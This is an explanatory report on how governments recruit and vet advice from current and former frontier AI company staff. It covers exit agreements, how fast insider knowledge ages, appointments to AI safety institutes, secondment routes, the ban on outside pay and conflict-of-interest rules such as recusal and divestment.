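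Many people who advise governments on AI work for universities or nonprofits, and a former employee who talks to one of them may not legally count as talking to the government. The line between a company's secrets and a researcher's general skill is also unclear. For example, a researcher might tell an official something they learned from an unpublished experiment, such as that a certain kind of test often gives misleading results.

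The last two conversations are the most like ordinary policy advice, and the law protects them least. Whistleblower laws cover people with something to report, but an official deciding whether to restrict GPT 5.6 would more often have wanted help understanding how OpenAI worked and what its test results meant.

### Which secrets need protecting

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Competitors can sometimes cheaply copy a training method that was expensive to develop. Details of safeguards and computer systems can help attackers, which may be why OpenAI objected so strongly to researchers sharing information about its infrastructure. Staff might also write down fewer of their doubts if they expected colleagues to leak them, and the company would then know less about its own risks.

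These arguments support confidentiality agreements but do little to justify non-disparagement agreements, which add only a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets. A company might reply that unhappy former employees can be unfair, and that it pays severance partly to avoid public quarrels. That seems a reasonable bargain for most businesses, but it is much less reasonable for a frontier developer, because governments need honest opinions of the company from people who have worked there.

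Developers could keep their confidentiality agreements but allow confidential conversations with named government bodies about safety, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. Federal officials can already be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets without permission. California's SB 53 also has useful precautions. It exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on.

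Such an exception would still carry risks, because hackers break into government agencies and officials leave to work for competitors. Companies could reduce these risks by keeping model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and details of their security systems outside the exception. They could also set a date after which former staff may discuss training methods with officials.

The Right to Warn signers also wanted to protect public disclosure as a last resort. This would help if the government ignored a warning, but an employee who knew only some of the facts could publish something harmful by mistake. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures even to private safety groups. An exception only for disclosures to government avoids most of this problem, but it helps only if someone there can act on the warning. LawAI notes that California's attorney general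 has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law.

### How many people stay silent

There is no good estimate of how many people these agreements silence. Dozens of DeepMind employees joined an internal discussion of their lifelong clause, but Google has not disclosed how many people it binds. Six of the 13 Right to Warn signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This suggests that many employees are cautious, but contracts may not be the main reason, as with the anonymous signers of Pacing the Frontier. Employees may also fear for their jobs.

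Retaliation is hard to prove, which gives employees another reason for caution. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Other staff can't tell who is right, and may decide that speaking up is too risky.

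A clause can also silence people even if the company never enforces it. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But an employee with $2 million at stake who saw a 10% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking out, before legal fees. Kokotajlo and Liguori spoke anyway, but people who do so are the least affected by the restrictions, so we can't learn much from them about how the restrictions affect everyone else.

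From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of reports from covered employees. A low number of reports could mean that there was little to report or that few people dared to report it. An anonymous survey of former staff would be more informative. In the meantime, officials can ask each adviser which agreements they have signed, although OpenAI's old exit terms would have forbidden a former employee to answer truthfully.

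## Former AI company staff as advisers, and how fast their knowledge ages

Even when former employees are free to talk to the government, their knowledge of the company becomes more dated every month. Some of it goes out of date almost at once and some may stay useful for years, so their value as advisers depends on what officials want to ask.

### What goes out of date

Facts about current models go out of date fastest. At the end of April 2026, the UK's AISI was publishing its tests of OpenAI's GPT 5.5, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. By June, the White House was deciding who could use GPT 5.6. An engineer who left OpenAI in April might have seen GPT 5.6 in training, but would not have known how the finished model performed in tests.

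Inside knowledge also becomes less exclusive as companies release their models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations. In early June it offered everyone Fable 5, which it described as "Mythos-class" with extra safeguards (Masnick 2026). Most outsiders therefore waited about two months to try a model of that class. Anthropic's staff had a longer lead because they had the model before the announcement. Other releases may have gone differently. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at some tasks, such as front-end coding, although Moonshot said it trailed Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 overall (SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*).

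A model's release doesn't reveal how the company trained it, which experiments failed or what the staff worried about. A former employee's memory of these things can stay useful for longer, because outsiders have nothing to replace it with.

Practical skill should last longer than facts about a particular model, because most of what a tester learns on one model also applies to the next. But testing methods change too. ABC News notes that companies now deploy many models as agents, which carry out tasks for the user. Someone who learned to test chatbots in 2023 would have a lot to learn before testing agents.

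Former staff's knowledge of how a company makes decisions may last longest. This includes who can overrule the safety team, how a bad test result affects the launch date, and which internal documents should exist. The same people often run a company for years, so someone who left three years ago might still be able to tell an official whom to ask and what to ask for.

There is little direct evidence for this, though, and companies can change course suddenly. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful governmental purpose", and the deal surprised some of its own AI researchers, according to Transformer. If they didn't expect it, someone who had left in 2023 probably wouldn't have either.

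### How long companies think knowledge stays valuable

Some companies' estimates of how fast this knowledge ages are visible in their non-compete clauses, which stop people who leave from joining a competitor for a set time. TechSpot reports, citing former employees, that Google DeepMind's non-competes often lasted six months for people who worked on its Gemini models and could last a year for senior researchers. Some spent that time on garden leave, on full pay but not working. California bans non-competes, but British courts enforce them if they are a reasonable way to protect a legitimate business interest.

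Because companies have to pay for garden leave, it is better evidence of how long knowledge stays valuable than a clause that costs them nothing. If DeepMind pays a senior researcher, say, £30,000 a month for a full year, it presumably thinks that keeping the researcher away from competitors is still worth £30,000 in the twelfth month. The longer terms for senior staff also fit the idea that knowledge of plans and decisions stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular model.

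The length of a non-compete is still only rough evidence of how long a company's secrets stay useful. A non-compete also denies competitors the researcher's skill, which would be valuable even if every secret had expired, and it may discourage people from resigning at all. One former employee, quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, called a year "forever in AI" and asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" For both reasons, companies may set terms longer than the useful life of their secrets. But DeepMind might also want two years and settle for one because a court could refuse to enforce more. Google defends its terms as in line with the market and says it applies them selectively, according to Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025).

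DeepMind's publication rules are more direct evidence of how fast knowledge ages, because they restrict information rather than people. In 2025 the lab introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting (Fortune, 2026). DeepMind is apparently content for competitors to read these papers after six months, but it may never publish its most valuable results, which probably stay sensitive for longer.

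These figures suggest that much of the commercially valuable knowledge lasts between six months and a year, and that some lasts longer. A senior researcher who spends a year on garden leave before joining a regulator arrives with knowledge that is already a year old, unless the company agrees to release them early.

### When a current employee becomes the better source

A government may have to choose between a former employee whose knowledge is ageing and a current employee who is up to date but has a stake in the answer. The Crawford and Sobel model, which places policies on a scale from 0 to 1, can be used to compare them. In that model, the government's expected squared error after advice from a mildly biased current employee (b = 0.05) is about 0.016.

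Suppose a former employee has no bias. The squared error of their advice is then zero on the day they leave and grows by 0.0013 a month. It reaches 0.0156 after 12 months and shortly afterwards passes 0.016, the squared error of a current employee's advice. The former employee is therefore the better adviser for about a year, after which the current employee is better.

The rate of 0.0013 is invented, because nobody has measured the real one. It is what one would get if new developments moved the right policy up or down at random by about 0.036 in a typical month. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

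| Assumption | Months until the current employee is the better adviser |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 12 |
| Knowledge ages twice as fast | 6 |
| Knowledge ages half as fast | 25 |
| Current employee is barely biased (b = 0.01) | 3 |
| Current employee is more biased (b = 0.10) | 24 |
| Former employee keeps a few shares (b = 0.02) | 7 |
| Former employee keeps enough shares to be as biased as the current one (b = 0.05) | 0 |
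| A grievance sincerely shifts the former employee's view by 0.05 | 10 |
| A grievance sincerely shifts it by 0.10 | 5 |

A former employee who keeps enough shares to be as biased as a current one is no better an adviser at first, and becomes a worse one every month as their knowledge goes out of date.

The table's rows for a grievance assume that the former employee says what they believe and that the official takes it at face value. A shift of 0.05 then adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error. If the former employee exaggerates to hurt the company, and the official knows it, the official has to discount the advice, and the error starts at 0.016, the same as for shares that cause an equal bias. An aggrieved former employee may still be worth hearing alongside a current one, because their biases point in opposite directions.

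Real cases can be more complicated than any row of the table. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic but kept his equity in OpenAI, and he has a grievance against both. He also spent only four months at Anthropic, so his knowledge of the company was limited even when it was current.

The calculation also assumes that the right policy moves at random. If it moves steadily in one direction, for example because each new model is more dangerous than the last, the error grows with the square of time. A former employee's error that reached 0.0156 after 12 months would have been 0.004 after six months and would be 0.062 after two years. They could avoid much of this error by allowing for the trend.

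Officials can consult former staff who left at different times, so they don't need a single cut-off date. They could ask someone who left recently about the current model, someone who left two years ago about how to design a test, and someone who left even earlier about how the company handles bad news.

### Three researchers who joined governments

Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. He left in early 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and later became METR. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI.

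He had left OpenAI more than three years earlier. If squared error grows by 0.0013 a month, advice based only on what he remembered from there would have had a squared error of about 0.05, three times that of the mildly biased current employee. The government was getting his practical skill and his nonprofit's more recent experience of testing models, much more than any secrets.

VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to preventing human extinction, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Selling shares or waiting longer after leaving OpenAI would not have answered this objection, because it was about his beliefs.

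Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind as research director and later became its chief scientist. He had worked on safety at DeepMind and, before that, at OpenAI, where he helped develop a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge an answer they couldn't have worked out alone. His inside knowledge was much more recent than Christiano's when he joined, and a research method like this one should stay useful for years.

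Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI, became AISI's chief technology officer, and in 2025 also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. At OpenAI she worked on how companies and governments should make decisions about advanced AI, so most of her knowledge ages slowly.

Early critics of the British institute complained that it put extreme future risks ahead of existing harms such as discrimination. Hiring may have contributed, since Christiano, Irving and Leung all came from safety or governance work, where people tend to worry about extreme risks. A government that recruits only from those teams gets people with a good reason to leave a company, but it may hear too little from the engineers who build and sell the products.

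### The Collin Burns case

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. He had most recently worked at Anthropic, and before that at OpenAI, where he studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Within days he no longer had the job, and accounts of what happened differ.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall to direct CAISI instead of Burns, who was still going through onboarding. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell originally wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, but later corrected the story.

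According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. SAN also attributes his departure to his ties to the company and says he lasted four days. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) also says four days and mentions a lack of internal vetting. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News said the director "was hired and then fired within days".

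Both versions could be true, since Commerce may have turned to Fall during the onboarding because the White House objected to Burns. Commerce gave no reason for dropping someone it had just chosen, and the reason the Post reported fits the politics of the time. However, the shorter reports may be based on the Post's, so their agreement is weak evidence. If the Post is right, the vetting failed at an easy step, because a candidate's last employer is one of the first things anyone would check.

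Burns was caught in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though his work had nothing to do with it. Talks had broken down earlier in the year, and lawsuits had followed (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

Parts of the administration were evidently still willing to use Anthropic's model, Mythos, while the White House would not let one of the company's former researchers run the centre that tests such models. On 17 April, days before Burns's removal, the White House described a meeting with Anthropic's Dario Amodei as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos. The week after the removal, Transformer reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let other agencies use it too,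 while Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic".

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, but he had not come from a frontier developer. He resigned after three months.

### Money, politics and competition

People can object to an appointee like Burns on financial, political or competitive grounds, and each kind of objection needs a different answer.

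A former employee may still own shares in the company, which creates a financial conflict of interest. The shares can also rise in value after the person leaves. In April 2026 Google invested in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, and Anthropic was already discussing a funding round at more than $900 billion, according to Transformer. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the lower valuation would be worth about $2.6 million at the higher one. Selling the shares removes this conflict. The published accounts of Burns's removal focus on where he had worked and don't mention any shares.

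Critics sometimes extend the financial objection to much less direct ties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes staff whom Jason Matheny, a Biden adviser, brought into the White House. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest, but a tie through a nonprofit's funder is much weaker than owning shares, and the staff might have supported the policies without it.

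The political objection is that the appointee belongs to the wrong side. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. An official who believed this might see any former Anthropic researcher as part of the strategy, even one who owned no shares in the company.

Advisers can also lose political trust quickly. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then joined OpenAI. In July 2026 a senior Pentagon official publicly attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

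Other developers might object on competitive grounds. CAISI's director can learn about unreleased models from several companies. OpenAI or Google might worry that a director who had just left Anthropic would treat Anthropic more gently, or would later return there with their secrets. Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have reassured OpenAI a little and worried Google more. The concern is reasonable for anyone who goes straight from one company to testing its competitors, but there is no public sign that it contributed to his removal.

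An appointee can sell shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. Ethics rules may also require a waiting period after leaving a company. Burns could have done all of this and still been unacceptable to a White House that distrusted people from Anthropic. After seeing this, some other researchers may be less willing to give up a well-paid job for a post they could lose within a week.

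### Keeping up after leaving

Former staff can slow the ageing of their knowledge, but every way of doing so makes them depend on somebody.

The easiest way for former staff to stay up to date is to keep talking to old colleagues. This can maintain their practical skill and general understanding, but those colleagues are usually bound by confidentiality agreements and may risk their jobs if they say too much. An adviser who relies on them also has a reason not to criticise their work too harshly. The colleagues may also change companies. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data firm Zeki reported by Fortune. An adviser with a few friends from DeepMind might therefore soon have contacts at several developers, and could compare what they say but would also have more people they would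 rather not offend.

Advisers can read published research without anyone's goodwill, but companies decide what to publish and when, and the results they leave out are often the ones a regulator most needs. Papers that came out six months late would still be very useful if they covered everything. The squared error in the calculation above would stay at about 6 × 0.0013, or 0.008, which is half the error left by the mildly biased employee.

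Advisers get the most current knowledge from access to company systems. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's new models, CAISI researchers tested the company's safeguards. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A former employee who helps with tests like these learns about current models without relying on friends.

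But the company then controls much of what the adviser sees, and sometimes what the public hears about it. The public learned of the praise for Anthropic's safeguards through Anthropic's own account, and by August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Testers also learn only about the version the company provides. When AISI published its results for GPT 5.5 in April, James Aung of AISI pointed out that the tests had not covered GPT 5.5 Cyber, the version OpenAI was about to give to people who defend computer networks.

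## Secondments, part-time appointments and advisory seats for current company staff

A government that wants up-to-date knowledge of frontier models can borrow people who still work for the developers. An expert who remains a company employee during such a posting is on secondment. These experts' knowledge stays current, but they still hold equity in the company and expect to return to it, so how far to trust them depends a lot on the job the government gives them.

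Suppose the Commerce Department had borrowed an OpenAI engineer in June 2026, while the White House was deciding what to do about GPT 5.6. The engineer might have explained how OpenAI tested the model's hacking skills and helped government staff repeat the tests. The engineer would have had a reason to leave out results that reflected badly on the company, but other people could have checked much of what they were told. The engineer might also have recommended whether to restrict the model. Officials could have allowed for bias in that recommendation, but they would have had to guess how much the engineer's shares had affected it. If the engineer had instead decided which customers could use the model, any bias would have directly shaped the policy.

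As in Crawford and Sobel's model, letting a company engineer decide makes sense only if the official knows the engineer's bias is small. Governments should generally ask company staff for facts, hear their recommendations alongside other people's, and leave decisions to officials with no stake in the outcome.

### The legal routes

The legal routes into government match this distinction only loosely, and differ more in who pays and for how long. The agency directs the work in all of them except the representative's seat on a committee. The details of the first four routes come from the Institute for Law & AI.

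| Route | Who pays | How long | Limits on the work | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | Agency, home employer or both | Two years, extendable to four | Can lead projects but not supervise federal staff | Much the same as for regular staff |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Agency (up to about $163,000 a year in 2025), or the home employer if the person waives government pay | Up to two years if more than half-time; otherwise renewable | No supervising, no final policy decisions, no work that regular staff do | Same as for regular staff |
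| Schedule A appointment | Agency | From 60 days a year for a critical need to four years for an exchange programme | Few | Same as for regular staff |
| Special government employee (a status added to a hiring route) | Agency, home employer or both | No more than 130 days expected in a year | Depend on the hiring route | Somewhat lighter |
| Representative on an advisory committee | Usually the home employer | The committee's term | Speaks for an outside interest | Mostly exempt |
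| UK secondment | Usually the home employer, which the department may reimburse | Usually up to two years | Depend on the agreement | Civil service standards, applied through the agreement |

The IPA has the most flexible funding rules, but for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, can't use it. A tester at METR, a nonprofit, could join CAISI on an IPA assignment while METR kept paying their salary. The institute suggests that Congress might open the IPA to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

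An agency can bring in company staff as experts or consultants, but may not use them for work its own employees do. This could make it hard for CAISI to use them to test models, since its employees do that. Schedule A, a collection of hiring powers, has fewer restrictions, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can add to it without asking Congress.

People on any of these routes may also qualify as special government employees, a status limited to 130 days a year, or about half the working year. Public Citizen's *Ethics Rules that Apply to SGEs and Elon Musk* treats this limit as one of the two most binding conflict rules for such employees. But it is less strict than it sounds, because the agency only has to estimate the days in good faith beforehand, and someone who unexpectedly goes over keeps the status for the rest of the year.

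US advisory committees can have two kinds of outside member. Special government employees give their own judgement and must follow conflict-of-interest law. Representatives speak for a group, such as chip makers or trade unions, and aren't expected to be impartial, so most of the ethics rules don't apply to them. This is reasonable if everyone knows whose view they are hearing. But in 2004 Congress's audit office found that some agencies had appointed people for their personal expertise but classed them as representatives, which exempted them from the conflict rules.

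The United Kingdom does not use most of these categories. A department and a company sign an agreement, and the employee joins the department temporarily. The department expects them to declare their interests and follow the Civil Service Code, which requires impartiality. Britain has no equivalent of the American ban on outside pay, so managing conflicts of interest depends heavily on how well officials write and enforce each agreement.

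### The ban on outside pay

US federal employees may not take pay from anyone else for their government work. Under the U.S. Code, both the official who receives the money and the company that pays it commit a crime. Without exceptions, no developer could keep an engineer on salary during a stint at CAISI. But the ban does not cover:

- special government employees
- people who work for the government without pay
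- company staff on exchanges under one particular federal law
- some reservists on active duty, whose employers may make up their lost wages.

Officials may also stay in a former employer's pension, health or stock bonus plan. The ban therefore matters most for company staff who want to take a full-time, salaried government job for a year or two. Their difficulty is usually unvested equity.

The Office of Personnel Management set up the US Tech Force to bring technologists into government, including some on unpaid leave from technology companies. It asked the Justice Department whether these employees' company shares could keep vesting during their leave. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), by the department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that they generally can. The statute's ban on outside pay covers only payments with an "intentional, direct link" to government service. The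 lawyers found no such link if the company had granted the shares earlier, under its standard terms, and would let them vest during other kinds of leave too.

In the lawyers' example, the shares vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, and the employee spends one of those years in government. Four of the 12 instalments therefore vest during the posting. If the grant were worth $1.2 million, the employee would receive $400,000 of shares that year, far more than their federal salary.

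The lawyers describe these shares as "previously-earned", which is debatable because they vest only while the person remains employed by the company. This also gives the company some power over the employee while they are away. An official who annoyed the company badly enough could lose both their job there and their unvested shares.

The opinion also fits frontier developers less well than other technology companies. It assumes a large, publicly traded company with varied customers, and it leaves out start-ups and top executives. OPM had told the lawyers that the typical recruit would be young and fairly inexperienced, would work on separate technology projects, and would not make policy. But an OPM spokesperson said the ruling would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers companies were sending, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*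 (2026). One of those companies was OpenAI, which was not publicly traded.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wants to use the ruling more widely. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026), he argues that hardly anyone worth recruiting from industry would come if they had to forfeit their unvested shares, and he promises more exchange programmes. He is probably right about recruitment. The engineer in the earlier example, who would have lost $1 million by resigning, could spend two years in government on these terms without losing any of it.

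### The Tech Force

Most Tech Force members are early-career engineers on two-year terms, not people on leave from a company. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), about 30 companies had agreed to provide managers by January 2026. Besides OpenAI, the partners include Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and xAI, and OPM later added others such as Scale AI and Cognition AI.

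Tech Force hiring has been slow. Only 10 people had started by May and about 500 by November, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is still a lot by federal standards, since the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that his office would have refused to let people with AI stock advise on AI. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was bringing in people with outside loyalties after pushing out thousands of its own technologists. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* that even Kupor would not rule out conflicts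 of interest.

The official answer is that managers on leave recuse themselves from anything that affects their own company. This should work tolerably well for someone from Microsoft repairing a benefits website, but much less well for someone from OpenAI helping an agency choose AI tools. It would be nearly useless at a regulator of frontier models, where almost every decision affects OpenAI or its few competitors. The Tech Force is mainly meant to modernise government technology, and its terms would be a poor template for borrowing people to regulate AI.

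The public knows which companies take part, but much less about the people they send. In March it was unclear how many managers would join on leave from those companies, and the November figure of 500 does not separate them from other recruits.

### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. They kept their civilian careers. US law counts reserve officers as special government employees during active duty for training, so the ban on outside pay does not apply to their company salaries.

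Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four executives would not step back from their companies' business with the Defense Department. OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of their commissioning. An Army spokesman said the officers would not make purchasing decisions, but a month later an official could not tell Defense One (2025) what they would be working on.

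The rules were clearer by June 2026, when three more executives joined. Members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, file a confidential financial disclosure, and have lawyers review each task, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). They may not take part in choosing suppliers. The Army may have tightened its rules after the criticism, or the 2025 report may have been about the executives' company jobs and the 2026 rules about their Army work.

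These officers don't make the decisions, but their recommendations can matter a great deal. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first four with influencing investments in munitions factories and "foundational strategies for autonomous systems". Such a strategy can shape what the Army buys for years, even if the officers who influenced it never see a bid. Because the disclosures are confidential and the Army has given few details of the work, outsiders can't check whether the lawyers set the right limits on it.

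Strict recusal also limits the advice a government can get. The Army's chief technology officer told DefenseScoop that Sankar, as a reservist, may not be involved in any AI programme but has been very helpful on managing talent. This keeps Palantir's interests out of the Army's AI work, but the Army loses Sankar's advice on the subject he presumably knows best.

### The White House and its science council

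David Sacks had much more influence than any of these officers. He became the White House's AI and crypto czar in January 2025 as a special government employee, while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes him and Sriram Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Both worked with a National Economic Council official to influence Congress and promote federal law that would override state AI laws.

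Sacks was formally an adviser, and the president made the final decisions. But if a president relies on an adviser to design policy and mostly accepts the result, the adviser comes close to making those decisions. Special government employee status did not prevent this, because it limits how many days a person can work but not how much power they have. The public at least knew about the conflict of interest, because the White House published the waivers that let Sacks work on matters affecting his investments.

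Sacks left that role in 2026 for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members also include leaders of technology companies. The council can recommend policies but not adopt them. Its members gain regular access to the president, although the heads of very large companies probably already had it.

Painter said in Goldman (2024), *Elon Musk’s budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a ‘dangerous combination’*, that outsiders with known conflicts may advise the government if their committee obeys the transparency rules, which require public meetings and records. Those rules help less with informal conversations, since a company leader could give careful advice in a public session and then lobby an official over dinner.

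Governments have also tried screening what such advisers see. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, sat on a Pentagon innovation board while he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent. He said staff screened his communications so that he would not learn about the companies' business with the Defense Department. This may have kept him from passing on useful secrets, but he could still recommend that the Pentagon use more of the kind of technology Google sells.

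### An Energy Department committee

In February 2026 the Energy Department named 21 members of a new science advisory committee, including William Dally of NVIDIA and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026). Members can influence what research the department pays for, though officials make the final choice. The department's laboratories run supercomputers with NVIDIA chips, so NVIDIA could gain if the committee advises spending more on computing.

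The department announced the members' names and said the committee would give "independent advice". That description fits special government employees, who must stay out of matters that affect their employers. If Dally and Kohli sit as representatives instead, the department should say so, so that readers of the committee's reports know to treat their views as the industry's.

Both men are senior researchers, and a committee like this could use their knowledge well by asking them factual questions, such as how much computing a proposed experiment would need. The other 19 members include people who could question those answers, such as Michael Mahoney, who works on AI at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

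### A reserve corps for emergencies

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, which would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits and vet them in advance. They would train together, perhaps twice a year, and the government would call them up for a few days or weeks in a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model. The rest of the time they would do their normal jobs, which would keep their skills current at no cost to the government. They would serve as special government employees, so their employers could top up their federal pay.

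Ordinary hiring is much too slow for a crisis, and even the quicker routes into government often take three to six months. The U.S. Army has cut its process for commissioning civilian specialists from more than 18 months to about six, which is still too long for an emergency that lasts two weeks. The best argument for the corps is therefore that it prepares people in advance.

But companies may refuse to release their staff, as the institute acknowledges. In a serious AI incident, every developer's security team would probably be working on its own systems just when the government wanted to borrow its members. The institute suggests job protections like those for military reservists, which would make it harder for a company to punish employees who left to help the government. A company could still quietly discourage its best people from enrolling, and those who did enroll might feel that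 their colleagues needed them more.

A company whose own model caused the crisis might be eager to help because, as the institute points out, joining the response could limit the damage to its reputation and perhaps its legal liability. Its engineers would know the model best, but they would also have the most to gain from a finding that someone else was at fault. Federal criminal law bars even special government employees from official work that directly affects their employer's finances, so these engineers might need a waiver before they could help as officials.

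Suppose the corps had 200 members, 120 of them from frontier developers, and thieves stole a model from a developer that employed 40 of those 120. If the other developers released only half of their 80 reservists, the government would have 40 company experts with no direct tie to the stolen model, and 80 people from universities and elsewhere. That team would be useful even without anyone from the affected developer. The government could still question that developer's 40 experts as witnesses, without making them officials.

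Former officials told the institute that civilian reserves are prone to confusion over who is in charge, so the plan includes regular exercises. Companies might also object to rivals' employees seeing their secrets during a response. It's also unclear which agency should run the corps, because NIST understands AI but has little experience of emergencies, and Homeland Security, which has that experience, puts off some of the researchers the corps would need.

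The corps still looks worth trying, on a small scale and with plenty of members from outside the companies. Reservists could examine the stolen model's capabilities, search for signs of its use and explain what a proposed fix would do. Permanent officials should decide whether to shut down a company's systems, because a reservist might be back at work for that company, or its main competitor, the following week.

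## Recusal, divestment, disclosure and cooling-off periods

A government that wants help from someone with company ties can keep them out of certain decisions, make them sell their shares, publish their interests, or make them wait before moving between company and government jobs. All of these rules reduce the risk of biased advice, but some also deprive the government of the knowledge it hired the person for.

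### The American criminal statute

The main US rule, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an official can't avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to a colleague. An official's financial interests also include those of a spouse, a minor child, a current employer and any company with which the official is negotiating about a job.

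A particular matter focuses on specific companies or people, or on an identifiable group of them. A decision about GPT 5.6 qualifies, and a testing rule for frontier developers almost certainly does too, because so few companies are frontier developers. A general plan for economic growth is usually not a particular matter.

The matter must also have a "close causal link" to the official's asset, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a guide from the Office of Government Ethics. An official who owns Anthropic shares clearly may not help decide whether Anthropic can release a model. It is less clear whether the same official may test an OpenAI model, because a bad result for OpenAI might or might not help Anthropic.

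Offenders can go to prison for up to a year, or five years if they broke the law wilfully. But TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 208*, a page of federal court statistics, showed only two prosecutions under the section in fiscal year 2026 as of August. This could be because most officials comply or because prosecutors rarely look for violations. The statute probably has most of its effect earlier, when ethics lawyers review a new employee's finances and tell them what to sell or avoid.

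Officials may keep small stakes in publicly traded companies. They can work on a matter that involves specific companies, such as a test of one developer's model, if they own no more than $15,000 of stock in those companies. For a rule that applies to companies generally, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Holdings in diversified funds are exempt whatever their size. Shares in a private company never qualify for an exemption, however little they are worth.

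Anyone with a larger stake has to recuse themselves, sell it, or get a waiver. Recusal lets the employee keep the stake, but the agency has to find somebody else to do the work. At a testing centre with just over 20 staff, there may be nobody else with the right skills.

### An engineer joins a testing agency

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example leaves a frontier developer after two years to join CAISI. They own 2,000 vested shares worth $1 million, and by resigning they forfeit 2,000 unvested shares worth the same amount. How quickly they can sell the vested shares depends on where they worked.

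| Former employer | Publicly traded? | What the engineer can do with vested shares |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft | Yes, for many years (DeepMind through its parent, Alphabet) | Sell them all, within the usual insider trading rules |
| xAI | Since June 2026, as part of SpaceX | Sell them once any restrictions from the listing allow it |
| Anthropic | Since 19 November 2026 | Sell 10% on the first day and the rest later |
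| OpenAI | Apparently not, as of early December 2026 | Sell only when the company arranges or permits it |

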